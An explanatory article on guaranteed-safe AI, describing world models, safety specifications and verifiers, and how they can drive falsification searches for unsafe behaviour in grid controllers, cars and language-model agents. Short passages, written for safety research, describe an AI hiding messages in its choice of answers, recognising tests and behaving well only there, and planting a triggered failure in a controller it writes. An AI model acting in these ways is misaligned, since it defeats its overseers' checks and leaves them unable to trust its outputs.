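# Guaranteed-safe AI world models and specifications as tools for finding unsafe behaviour

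## What was guaranteed-safe AI meant to build, and how could it be used for testing?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for keeping advanced AI systems safe by mathematical proof. It borrows from formal verification, in which engineers prove that a program or machine meets a written requirement. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave the family its name and a common definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper whose seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

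Developers mostly check a new model by running evaluations and by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave. Both methods find real failures, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that neither reliably quantifies the remaining risk. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day. They want AI developers to be required to show that a system is safe if its risk is above some threshold, as aircraft makers already are.

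Researchers may never produce the proofs that guaranteed-safe AI depends on. David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, gave an earlier version of the plan only "about 30%" odds of working in time, in a remark collected in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*. Without the proofs, engineers would have no guarantee of safety, but they could still use most of the models and specifications built for them. They could run AI systems inside the models and look for failures.

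### The three components

The world model describes how the environment responds to the AI system's actions. The safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable, in the world model's terms. The verifier checks the system against the specification and reports how strong the assurance is.

Without a world model, a verifier can only check relations between a program's inputs and outputs. That is enough for a rule such as "never print a password", but not for "never injure a pedestrian", because the injury happens outside the program. Checking the second rule requires a model of how steering commands affect pedestrians.

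Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, that it over-approximate those effects, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence by one of the paper's co-authors, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. This prediction is vague, but a proof that covers every temperature below 50 also covers the true one. The same approach helps with people, whom nobody can model accurately. The model can include a set of things a person might do, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe against each of them.

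### One proposed action at the gate

This design uses proof gating, which means the AI system's output goes to the verifier before it can affect the world. Only an output with a checked proof gets through.

Dalrymple and colleagues list DNA synthesis as one application, and the later defence sketches some of the biology. Suppose an AI system for bioengineering proposes that a laboratory make a viral sequence. The world model describes how each protein that the sequence codes for interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of membrane. The specification forbids any interaction that would let the virus into the cell, and the verifier tries to prove that no such interaction exists. The order goes to the synthesiser only if the proof succeeds, with a certificate that outsiders can check.

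The gate would also stop some harmless orders. As the defence concedes, this specification rules out certain gene therapies because they work by entering human cells. A refusal therefore shows only that the verifier found no proof of safety, not that the sequence is dangerous.

If many answers satisfy the specification, a system could also use its choice among them to send a hidden message or cause a hidden effect. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring a second proof showing that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which limits its influence to one bit.

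A DNA order is a single output, but often the thing being checked is a policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions. The proof then has to cover everything the policy might do over some period of time. Long periods are hard, partly because errors in the world model add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. If ε is one in a thousand, that lower bound falls to about 37% after a thousand steps.

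This is one reason to approve a policy for a short period and then check again. Another approach is to add a simple backup controller, so that the verifier only has to show that the backup could still rescue the system a couple of steps from now. That is much easier than showing that the advanced policy will always be safe. A monitor can also compare incoming data with the model's predictions during operation and switch to the backup when they diverge.

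### Proving that no failure exists, and finding one

Let *M* be the set of all the ways the environment can behave according to the world model. A proof of safety shows that the policy meets the specification in every member of *M*. Falsification searches for a single member of *M* in which the policy breaks the specification, and the resulting run is called a counterexample.

Each statement is the negation of the other, but establishing them takes very different work. A proof has to cover cases nobody has looked at, so it usually requires some insight into how the policy works inside. A search requires a test harness, which generates situations, runs the policy in them and checks the results. The harness only has to observe what the policy does, so the policy can be a neural network that no one understands.

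A proof or a counterexample establishes whether a policy is safe within the model. A failed attempt to find either is much less informative, because a safe policy may be too hard for the verifier to analyse, and a search for counterexamples may miss the cases where a policy is unsafe.

Probabilistic specifications are harder to test because a single bad run doesn't show a violation. If a specification allows a subsystem at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C, one run that reaches 16°C is consistent with it. The tester has to estimate how often such runs occur.

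### The verifier ladder

Dalrymple and colleagues place proof and testing on a single scale, which ranks verifiers from 0 to 10 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee. |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests. |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that outsiders can audit the results and compare systems. |
| 3 | Runs property-based tests: a template for a situation, with the details filled in at random, alongside the best current automated evaluations. |
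| 4 | Does black-box fuzzing: an automated tool watches how the system responds and picks new inputs to fool it. |
| 5 | Does white-box fuzzing: the tool also looks at the system's internal states and tries to flip them, to reach behaviour that ordinary inputs miss. |
| 6 | Uses probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran forever. |
| 7 | Combines that eventual coverage with white-box fuzzing, and starts where trouble seems likeliest. |
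| 8 | Does the same, with a formula for how much of the state space a finite run has covered. |
| 9 | Gives a sound bound: the true probability of failure, relative to the model, is no higher than the stated figure. A formal proof that the probability is zero belongs here. |
| 10 | Gives a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read, understand and check. |

Levels 1 to 5 are ordinary testing, with each level choosing the next test better than the one before. A level 3 harness for a driving system might fix the template "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle" and draw the speeds, distances and weather at random. If the car braked late in rain, a level 4 tool would run more tests in rain. A level 5 tool would also examine the car's software, perhaps the part that registers pedestrians, and search for scenes that switch that part off.

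Levels 6 and 7 achieve complete coverage only in the limit of infinite computation. In the defence, the co-author acknowledges that an estimate at these levels may have missed a whole region of failures, so nobody can rely on the figure, although it becomes more trustworthy as the computation continues. Level 8 is the first at which a tester can stop after a finite time and state how much remains unexamined.

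Dalrymple and colleagues require level 8, 9 or 10 for strong guarantees. Their definition of guaranteed-safe AI is looser and accepts an "asymptotic guarantee", which levels 6 and 7 provide, so a system could meet the definition but not the paper's own standard for strong guarantees. They think level 9 is enough where there is a formal proof, since people need to trust only the program that checks the proof, which can be written in a few hundred lines of code.

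The testing fallback is therefore a lower level on the same scale. It also keeps its level on the paper's two other scales, which rank world models and specifications. At level 0 of the world-model scale, there is no explicit model. Level 1 is a black-box simulator trained on data. At level 2, machine learning generates causal models, and developers check that it gives enough credence to those human scientists have proposed. At level 3, human experts audit the causal models in full. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. Level 5 again has no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. Specifications range from none at all, through hand-written rules for a few tractable properties, to a complete account of everything people might want.

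The three rankings are largely independent. A team with an expert-audited model and a good hand-written specification might fail to get any sound bound and still be able to run level 4 fuzzing inside the model. The team could fuzz many programs without a world model, but that would show only what the program printed. With the model, it could also check what happens to the power grid or the pedestrian.

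### An early proposal to test instead

The idea of keeping the simulated world but relaxing the rigour is older than the 2024 paper. In 2023, Kolly and Segerie explained an early form of Dalrymple's plan online in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*. Language models close to human-level generality would help experts write a formal model of much of the world. Developers would train a policy inside this model and then prove limits on how badly the policy could behave. The proof would use model checking, an automated method for establishing what a system can and cannot do in a formal model. Kolly and Segerie compared the world model to a blend of Google Earth, the video game *Grand Theft Auto* and the space-flight game *Kerbal Space Program*.

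A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* called this "infeasible rigor" and presumed that the aim was more than 95% confidence of success. The commenter expected to reach about 80% by accepting a less precise world model, evaluating the AI in a variety of simulated worlds, and showing that its alignment is not too sensitive to the choice of world. Jake Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox* (2022) inspired this alternative. It proposes evaluating AI systems inside simulations that restrict what they can know, so that they have less opportunity to deceive their evaluators.

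The 80% is the commenter's hunch, offered without a calculation, about how likely the whole approach is to succeed. It is not a bound on the probability of failure.

Another commenter replied that the suggestion misread the plan. The commenter described the world model as "more like a very coarse projection of the world than a simulation" and said Dalrymple was aiming for safety, not alignment. On this reading, the plan allows for a thoroughly hostile AI, because the AI would sit in sealed hardware and could only propose policies for checking.

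The point about alignment barely weakens the fallback, because testers can look for breaches of a safety specification without asking whether the AI has good values. The point about coarseness is more serious, since a projection may leave out details that a policy needs to run. Kolly and Segerie's video games suggest a detailed simulation, and Dalrymple proofread their post. But the 2024 definition, which favours over-approximation, is closer to the reply.

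Dalrymple has since replaced the version of the plan discussed in the thread with Safeguarded AI, his programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In March 2024 he added a note to his original draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, calling it largely outdated. One of the two explainers later reviewed their own post in the thread and suggested that the plan might "decay gracefully" if its builders gave up formal verification and relied on traditional software engineering. After two years, they still knew of no public prototype, even for a simple video game.

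### A controller or an agent

The test harness could run two kinds of policy that Kolly and Segerie describe. One is a high-level policy, almost a general intelligence, that might run for a week at a time and write the goals for other systems. The other is a narrow agent that does one small task, such as a robotic manipulation, for perhaps a minute. Developers would train the narrow agents in simulators that cover a small part of the world model in finer detail.

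The later defence leans towards the narrow kind. It recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is solid, and advises against it for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. Generality would come from repeating the workflow in many narrow domains. A powerful AI could stay in containment and write a controller for, say, a substation, and the verifier would examine the controller. But one reader in the 2023 thread wanted probabilistic guarantees for something like AutoGPT, an early program that let a language model pursue goals on its own, so that the work would be useful immediately.

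A substation controller sees only a stream of measurements, which a simulator can supply in full, and its specification can refer to voltages and temperatures. A general agent reads web pages and messages from people, so the test harness has to invent convincing versions of all of them. The agent's specification may contain a word like "harmful", which has no agreed formal meaning. The agent might also recognise that it is being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues worry about systems that detect features peculiar to the test environment and behave well only there. A small controller can't recognise a test itself, but the AI that wrote it could have planted a failure behind a trigger that testers are unlikely to hit.

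## How do a world model and a specification become a search for failures?

One example is a controller for a large battery connected to an electricity grid. The later defence of guaranteed-safe AI recommends the approach for this kind of domain. The grid should run at 50 hertz (Hz). When a power station fails, demand exceeds supply and the frequency drops, so the controller must release stored energy quickly. The specification requires the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz throughout a two-minute simulation. The controller and its numbers are fictional.

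### One pass through the loop

The tester first decides which features of a situation can vary, and over what ranges. This example needs only three: how much generation the grid loses (up to 300 megawatts), when the loss occurs, and how late the frequency readings reach the controller (up to half a second). A value for each feature defines one situation.

The search algorithm picks the three numbers and the test harness starts the simulation. At each step, the world model calculates the frequency, the controller reads it and sets the battery's output, and the model uses that output to calculate the next frequency. The harness records two simulated minutes. A monitor, a program that checks such records against the specification, then converts the record into a robustness value. The algorithm adds this value to its earlier results and picks three new numbers. The loop stops when a run's robustness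 value is below zero or the simulation limit is reached.

The search looks for a situation θ that minimises ρ(θ), the robustness value of the run that θ leads to. Any θ with ρ(θ) < 0 gives a counterexample.

Engineers have to test a large neural network from the outside like this even when they have all its weights, because there are too many to analyse (Corso, Moss et al., 2020, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*).

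Some features of a situation, such as wind power, change during the run. Testers usually describe such a feature by its values at a few moments, called control points, and interpolate between them, which can hide failures. Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi (2017), in *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a toy example in which the system fails only if the input jumps between 51% and 55% of the way through the run. Evenly spaced control points miss that window unless there are many of them, and every extra point makes the search harder. Their algorithm therefore searches over the points' times as well as their values. It begins with constant inputs and adds one point at a time.

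If the world model includes chance events, the harness also has to record the random numbers it used. Otherwise the tester can't replay the failure.

### Turning a rule into a score

A pass-or-fail check is enough to recognise a counterexample, but it gives every safe run the same result, so it doesn't show which ones came close to failing. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time, allows a finer measure. Signal temporal logic, the version engineers mostly use for physical systems, has rules for calculating this measure, called a robustness value.

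The smallest statements compare a quantity with a limit, as in "the frequency is at least 49.5". The robustness value of such a statement is the margin, here the frequency minus 49.5. Larger statements get their values from the smaller ones inside them:

| Statement | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| not A | The value of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| always A, during some period | The lowest value of A at any moment in the period |
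| eventually A, during some period | The highest value of A at any moment in the period |

The battery specification is "always (frequency at least 49.5 and frequency at most 50.5)". At frequency *f* the two margins are *f* − 49.5 and 50.5 − *f*, and the smaller of them equals 0.5 − |*f* − 50|. "Always" then takes the lowest value over the run:

ρ = min over *t* of (0.5 − |*f*(*t*) − 50|)

Suppose the search has tried three situations, and that in each of them the frequency strayed further below 50 Hz than above it.

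| Generation lost | Delay in readings | Lowest frequency | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 0.1 s | 49.7 Hz | 0.2 |
| 300 MW | 0.1 s | 49.55 Hz | 0.05 |
| 300 MW | 0.5 s | 49.4 Hz | −0.1 |

The run that reached 49.4 Hz is a counterexample. The run that stopped at 49.55 Hz met the specification, but its low score was a reason to look for failures among large losses.

Rules can also nest. The grid operator might add that whenever the frequency leaves the band between 49.8 and 50.2 Hz, it must return within 30 seconds. In temporal logic this becomes "always, eventually within 30 seconds, the frequency is within 0.2 Hz of 50". The monitor finds the best score in the 30 seconds after each moment, then takes the worst of these as the score for the run. If the frequency ever stays below 49.75 Hz for a full 30 seconds, the run scores below −0.05. Without the time limit, no finite run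 could break the rule, because the frequency might still recover after the simulation ended.

An example from Corso and colleagues shows how "not" works. Two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. If they are 450 feet apart horizontally and 120 feet apart vertically, the value of "less than 500" is 50 and the value of "less than 100" is −20. "And" takes the smaller value, −20, and "not" turns it into 20, which means the aircraft are 20 feet of vertical separation away from a violation.

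### Where the score gives poor guidance

Suppose the battery must also keep its charge above 20%. The frequency margin cannot exceed 0.5, while the charge margin may be 30 or 40. Joining the two requirements with "and" takes the smaller margin, so the combined score depends only on frequency until the charge is within half a percentage point of its limit. A search could drain most of the battery without the score reflecting that progress. Testers can rescale the quantities, but as Corso and colleagues note, they may not know the ranges in advance.

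Quantities that take only a few values cause a different problem. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) tested rules about which gear a simulated car is in. The gear is always a whole number, so the score stays at a fixed level, such as 0.5, over a wide range of inputs. A small change to the throttle leaves the score unchanged, which gives the search no information about which direction to move.

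The score also depends on only a single moment. A run that touches 49.55 Hz for an instant gets the same 0.05 as one that stays there for a minute, although an engineer would worry more about the second.

### Choosing the next test

Random sampling draws each situation independently and ignores the scores, so misleading scores don't affect it. It also gives the simplest estimate of how often failures occur. But it does badly when failures are rare. If one situation in 10,000 leads to a failure, 1,500 random runs have about a 14% chance of including a failure.

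The cross-entropy method draws situations from a probability distribution and keeps moving that distribution towards failures. A tester might draw 100 situations, keep the ten with the lowest scores, fit a new distribution to those ten and draw 100 more from it. If the ten worst runs mostly combine a large loss with slow readings, most of the next 100 will too. The tester keeps the lowest scores even when they aren't negative, because the early rounds may produce no failures to fit.

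The method is limited by the family of distributions it uses. Suppose the controller fails if the outage comes in the first few seconds or in the last few, but not in between. A single bell curve can't describe both groups, so the method will usually converge on one and stop sampling the other.

Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulators because it spends more computation on choosing each test. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores so far. The Gaussian process gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for any untried situation. Silvetti and colleagues use the prediction and its uncertainty to calculate the probability that the score is negative, then choose the next test at random in proportion to that probability.

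Suppose the prediction for one battery situation is 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A failure would be 2.5 standard deviations from the prediction, so its probability is about 0.6%. Another situation has a safer prediction of 0.15, but its standard deviation is also 0.15 because the search has tried nothing near it. Its probability of failure is about 16%, so the algorithm is about 25 times as likely to test it next.

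Gaussian processes become slow and inaccurate when situations have many parameters or the search has already run many tests. They also assume that similar situations get similar scores, which fails if a protective switch disconnects part of the grid at a precise threshold.

Tree search builds a situation in stages, whereas the methods so far choose all of it before the run begins. If one sequence of events has brought the frequency down to 49.6 Hz after 40 seconds, a tree search can return to that state and try several continuations. One variant, the rapidly exploring random tree, picks a target state at random, say 49.3 Hz with a nearly empty battery. It then finds the closest state it has already reached and searches for a disturbance that moves the grid towards the target. Another variant, Monte Carlo tree search, favours branches that have scored well. It adds one new disturbance to a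 branch, finishes the run with a simple default rule, and uses the result to update its estimate for every earlier choice on that branch.

This requires a simulator that can restart from a saved state or replay a run exactly. Long runs can need trees too large to build, and the random targets are wasted effort if the grid can reach only a small part of its state space.

Reinforcement learning trains a second policy to attack the one being tested. The attacker observes the state of the simulation, chooses the next disturbance and receives a reward for bringing the system closer to failure. It learns a rule for responding to any state rather than storing whole sequences, so it copes better with long runs and chance events. The method only needs a simulator that can reset and step forward. However, according to Corso and colleagues, training can take a great many simulations and is sometimes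 brittle.

A search that only minimises robustness may return failures that are too unlikely to matter. For example, the battery controller will fail if every power station in the country shuts down at once. Adaptive stress testing, which can use either tree search or reinforcement learning, looks for the most likely failure instead. The tester supplies a probability for each disturbance. At every step the attacker receives the logarithm of that probability as its reward, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable failing run gets the highest total reward. A failure that needs two independent one-in-a-hundred events gets about −9.2, while one that needs a single one-in-a-thousand event gets about −6.9, so the search favours the second.

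The result depends on the probabilities the tester assigns, which may be guesses. Because the reward favours the most likely failure, the search may keep returning slight variations on it and miss a rarer but worse one.

### Scenic and VerifAI

Two tools from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, let a team keep the model, the specification and the search separate. One of them, Scenic, is a programming language for describing situations. A Scenic program for the earlier driving scene might place a parked van at the kerb, put a pedestrian behind it at a random distance, and require that the van block the driver's view. Each run of the program produces one concrete scene that satisfies these conditions.

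The world model has two parts. The Scenic program defines the possible situations and how likely each is, and a separate driving simulator calculates what happens next, such as how a car brakes on a wet road.

VerifAI takes scenes from the Scenic program, sends them to the simulator, and checks each run with a monitor, which can be a temporal-logic formula or a scoring function that the tester writes. A sampler then uses the score to choose the next scene. The tester can switch between random sampling, cross-entropy, Bayesian optimisation and other samplers without changing the scene or the specification. VerifAI also stores the failures in a table so that engineers can look for common features. Berkeley researchers and their partners later used Scenic and VerifAI to choose tests for a real car on a track.

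VerifAI's sampler and monitor take the place of the verifier in guaranteed-safe AI. Testing the battery would mean replacing the driving simulator with a grid model and writing a new formula, but the search algorithms would need no changes. They can only explore what the description allows, so if the tester sets the longest delay in the readings to half a second, they will never try a delay of two seconds.

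### How well the searches work

Falsification tools compete every year in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for software that tests or verifies systems with both digital and physical parts. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tools on simulated systems that include a car's automatic transmission, a pacemaker and the ground-collision avoidance system of an F-16. Each tool gets ten trials per requirement, which is written as a temporal-logic formula, and each trial normally allows up to 1,500 simulations. The organisers count simulations because the teams use different computers. A separate program checks many of the reported counterexamples.

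Among the entrants, Ψ-TaLiRo uses Bayesian optimisation, CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, and GLLMPro uses a language model, GPT-5, to propose inputs based on the requirement and the scores so far. The table gives their results on four requirements for the transmission. Each cell shows how many of the ten trials found a counterexample and the average number of simulations those successful trials took.

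| Requirement | Random sampling | Ψ-TaLiRo | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for the first 20 s | 0 | 5 (1,132) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| After a shift into first gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 s | 10 (21) | 10 (10) | 10 (41) | 10 (36) |
| After a shift into fourth gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 s | 10 (48) | 10 (37) | 10 (23) | 10 (161) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 s | 10 (472) | 6 (782) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) |

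Ψ-TaLiRo's figures put Bayesian optimisation at a slight disadvantage, because the version tested spread one budget of 1,500 simulations over all ten transmission requirements. Part-X, another algorithm in the same toolbox, also uses Gaussian processes, but it divides the input space into regions and looks for violations of one requirement at a time. It found a violation of the 120 speed limit in all ten trials, after about 31 simulations on average.

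Random sampling never broke that limit in 15,000 simulations, while GLLMPro broke it on the first attempt every time. Breaking it takes nearly full throttle and almost no braking for the whole 20 seconds, and random inputs almost never combine the two. A language model that reads the words "throttle", "brake" and "speed" can guess this combination before running a simulation.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested this explanation with their own tool, which also uses a language model as the search algorithm. When they gave a small model only numbered inputs and scores, it needed about 25 simulations to break the speed limit and failed in one trial out of ten. When they added the names of the signals and the formula, it succeeded every time, after 1.4 simulations on average. A larger model with the full prompt matched or beat the best 2025 competition entry on 14 of 21 requirements, and on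 six of them it found a counterexample with its first simulation in every trial.

The same tool did badly where names gave no clue. On a benchmark in which a neural network positions a levitating magnet, the language model found a counterexample in one of ten trials, with at most 100 simulations per trial. Random sampling succeeded in all ten, using 39 simulations on average. The gear rules in the 2026 competition show a similar pattern, with GLLMPro needing over three times as many simulations as random sampling to break the fourth-gear rule.

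A world model written for experts to audit would probably have meaningful names throughout, which would give language models an advantage as searchers. But Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner, and the results support running several methods. For example, none of the 2026 entrants found a counterexample for the steam condenser, another neural-network benchmark. The year before, a tool called FReaK found one in all ten trials, after 45 simulations on average, but it did not enter in 2026. FReaK fits a simpler model to the system and calculates which states that model can reach, a technique borrowed from verification.

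The checking program also rejected some reported failures. FalCAuN, one of the entrants, samples signals only at separate moments, so it can miss what happens in between. For example, a run may seem to break the rule "eventually the speed exceeds 50" because the speed exceeded 50 only between two samples.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent's run is a sequence of tool calls and messages, with few quantities that have a natural margin, but temporal logic can still describe it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that temporal logic has become the dominant specification language in work on verifying such agents. Recent studies use it mainly to check what an agent has done or is about to do.

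In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) write rules such as "every search must eventually lead to a citation" and give each rule a weight. An agent's compliance score is the total weight of the rules it didn't break, divided by the weight of all the rules. If three rules have weights of 2, 1 and 1, breaking one of the lighter rules gives a score of 0.75. The same rules can block a tool call before it runs. When the system blocked offending calls once and gave a warning, compliance improved in five of the seven models tested.

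In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through an existing temporal-logic monitor. The recordings rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. On such recordings, a rule that depends on history, such as "make no payment without prior approval", amounts to flagging every payment. A test harness that generates its own runs could avoid this by logging approvals and times.

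Other work focuses on choosing the tests. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a method that uses earlier results to choose each new prompt for a language model, and marks every answer as a pass or a failure. *ProbeAgent* (2026) extends the idea to agents that edit code, browse websites or work in a terminal. It groups failures by cause and uses the explanations to build new tasks that the agent can run.

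A tester could combine the two lines of work by searching for tasks that lower an agent's compliance score. But that score is 1 for every run that breaks no rule, so it doesn't help find the first failure. The tester would need a score that falls before the agent breaks a rule, just as the battery's robustness value falls from 0.2 to 0.05 before anything goes wrong. If the rule forbids sending customer data outside the company, the score could drop when the agent opens a customer file, and again when it starts an email to an outside address.

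## Can a model made for proofs also run tests?

All the searches described so far need a model that can run, meaning one that returns a single next state at each step. A world model written for proofs may instead describe a range of next states, some of which may never occur in reality. Engineers can still test inside such a model, but they have to add parts to it and check the failures they find.

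### Errors in opposite directions

Suppose demand on the battery's grid can jump suddenly, for example when a steelworks switches on its furnaces. The largest possible jump is 80 megawatts (MW). The modellers don't know the exact figure, so they allow jumps of up to 100 MW, which makes their model an over-approximation.

If the verifier proves that the controller keeps the frequency within its limits after every jump up to 100 MW, the proof also covers every jump up to 80 MW. Covering the extra 20 MW can only make the proof harder to find.

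Tests in the same model are less trustworthy than proofs. Suppose a search finds that a jump of 95 MW pushes the frequency below 49.5 Hz in the model, but this can't happen on the real grid. The result is a spurious counterexample. Engineers who redesign the controller to prevent it would waste their time and might make the controller worse at handling smaller jumps.

Testers who want only real failures can use an under-approximation, which contains only things the real system can do. For example, they might test only jumps of the sizes in the grid's records, 20 to 60 MW. If the rest of the model is accurate, every failure they find is real. But if all the tests pass, they have learned nothing about jumps between 60 and 80 MW, which can happen and are probably the hardest to handle.

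Let *R* be the set of everything the real system can do, *O* an over-approximation of *R*, and *U* an under-approximation of *R*, so that *U* ⊆ *R* ⊆ *O*.

| Model | The policy is safe in every case | The policy fails in some case |
|---|---|---|
| *O* | It is safe in reality. | The failure may be spurious. |
| *U* | It may still fail in reality. | It fails in reality. |

An exact model would support both firm conclusions, but nobody has an exact model of a power grid. Software engineers face the same choice when they analyse programs. As *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness* explains, an over-approximate analysis misses no bugs but can raise false alarms, while an under-approximate one, such as ordinary testing, raises no false alarms but can miss bugs.

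Many engineering simulators leave out some behaviours that can really happen and include others that can't. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to model, and the developers approximated it with three extra springs fitted to data. The robot could beat most people, but the approximation has no certified error bound. The simulated ball may bounce too fast in some cases and too slowly in others, so neither a success nor a failure in simulation is certain to happen on the real table.

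### Models that leave choices open

A model is nondeterministic if it allows several outcomes without giving their probabilities. The load jump of "anything up to 100 MW" is one example, and a set of actions a person might take is another. Dalrymple and colleagues note that using such a set keeps a model of people readable.

Nondeterminism suits a search for failures because the search algorithm can set whatever the model leaves unspecified. The size of the jump becomes one more number to vary.

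Choices that recur throughout a run cause more trouble. Suppose the model allows demand to take any value between 900 and 1,000 MW at any moment. A search may defeat the controller by switching demand between the two extremes ten times a second, which the model permits even though no real set of customers does this. Testers would have to limit how fast demand can change, and they would need evidence for the limit.

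A nondeterministic model also can't be used to estimate how often failures occur. Suppose the controller fails after every jump above 75 MW. If a tester draws jumps uniformly between 0 and 100 MW, 25% of the runs fail, but if the upper limit is 80 MW, only about 6% do. Both figures depend on the distribution the tester chose, so neither shows how often the controller would fail on the real grid.

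Imprecise probability represents partial knowledge with a set of probability distributions instead of one, so the model gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability of an event. The records might show only that between 1% and 3% of jumps exceed 75 MW. The controller then certainly meets a specification that allows failures after 5% of jumps. If the specification allows only 2%, the verifier cannot certify the controller, because the true figure could be 3%.

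A tester can't draw samples from a probability given only as a range, such as 1% to 3%. One remedy is to have the search algorithm also choose the distribution, looking within the permitted set for one that makes the failure rate as high as possible, and then run enough simulations to estimate that rate. If the rate is above the specification's 2% limit, the tester has a counterexample to the probabilistic specification. It may be spurious, because the real distribution may produce fewer failures.

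Safeguarded AI, the programme Dalrymple founded, plans to build models of this kind. Its May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, by its current director Nora Ammann, calls for a common mathematical framework that can express random and nondeterministic behaviour. The framework must also handle Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can put a probability on. These features make proofs more cautious but leave testers without a distribution to sample.

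### "It's not a simulator"

In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dalrymple said it was a common misunderstanding to expect a roll-out, or simulated run, from a formal world model: "It's not a simulator." In his example, the model should let someone prove that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, even though it can't forecast the weather 15 years ahead.

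Dalrymple mentions energy arguments as one way to construct such proofs. An energy argument for the battery could go as follows. Suppose the spinning turbines on the grid hold 10,000 megajoules (MJ) of kinetic energy at 50 Hz. This energy is proportional to the square of the frequency, so at 49.5 Hz the turbines hold 98.01% as much, or 199 MJ less. If supply and demand balance before the jump, a jump of up to 100 MW takes at most 100 MJ from the turbines each second. A battery that always covers the whole jump within 1.9 seconds therefore limits the loss to 190 MJ, which keeps the frequency above 49.5 Hz.

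This short calculation covers every jump up to 100 MW without working out the frequency at any moment. A test harness couldn't use it to run the controller, because the controller needs frequency readings as input.

Dalrymple expects larger proofs to use assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component has a guarantee that holds under stated conditions. For example, the battery might be guaranteed to reach full power within 1.9 seconds at any temperature above freezing. The verifier can use this guarantee without a model of the battery's chemistry. But the harness has to simulate how much power the battery delivers at each moment during those 1.9 seconds, so someone also has to write a model of the battery.

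His account allows some numerical prediction. The assumptions behind a proof must be explicit scientific models that people can read, but the proof itself may use neural networks if it also shows that their approximation error is small. His example is the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, which are hard to solve, although it is easy to check how closely a proposed solution satisfies them.

A tester could run such a network as a simulator. If a proof showed that its predicted frequency was never wrong by more than 0.02 Hz, a predicted drop to 49.45 Hz would be a definite failure in the underlying model, while a drop to 49.49 Hz would be undecided. Proving a limit on the prediction's error is harder than checking that the prediction nearly satisfies the equation, because an approximate solution can do that at every moment and still drift far from the true solution over a long run, especially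 in a chaotic system.

Testers can't try any of this yet. In the interview, Dalrymple described the programme's world modelling as almost entirely theoretical so far and expected useful tools at the end of 2027.

### Probabilistic programs

Some of the world models that Dalrymple and his co-authors described in 2024 can be run as code, including epidemic and particle-physics simulators. They also call probabilistic programs a promising way to model the world for AI systems. A probabilistic program is code that makes random choices, such as the Scenic programs that generate driving scenes.

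People can run a probabilistic program or analyse its code without running it. Suppose a program draws the load jump uniformly between 0 and 80 MW. One run might give a jump of 37 MW. Analysing the code shows that the jump never exceeds 80 MW and that it exceeds 60 MW a quarter of the time. For more complicated programs, an exact analysis may take too long, and the verifier then has to estimate probabilities by sampling.

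Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write many of these programs, which people could then read and audit. They expect the main difficulty to be making the programs predict accurately.

The program also needs a probability for every random choice. If the modellers don't know how common large jumps are, "uniform between 0 and 80" implies much more knowledge than they have. The limit also excludes a jump of 85 MW, so the program isn't a safe over-approximation unless the modellers are sure of that limit.

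A mixed program avoids much of this. It could draw well-measured quantities at random, such as the noise in the frequency readings, and leave the load jump as an input that can take any value up to 100 MW. The verifier would have to prove safety for every value of the input, while the harness would try one value at a time. Of the formats that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss, this one looks best suited to both proofs and tests. It still wouldn't prevent the spurious failure at 95 MW, because the input could still go up to 100 MW.

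### Replaying a failure in a more detailed simulator

The simplest way to catch spurious counterexamples is to run each one again in a better model. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) does this with a neural network that imitates a slower model of the system. A tool searches the network for counterexamples and replays each one in the slower model. If no violation occurs there, the counterexample is spurious, so the tool excludes it from the search and tries again. It stops when it finds a true counterexample or runs out of time or memory.

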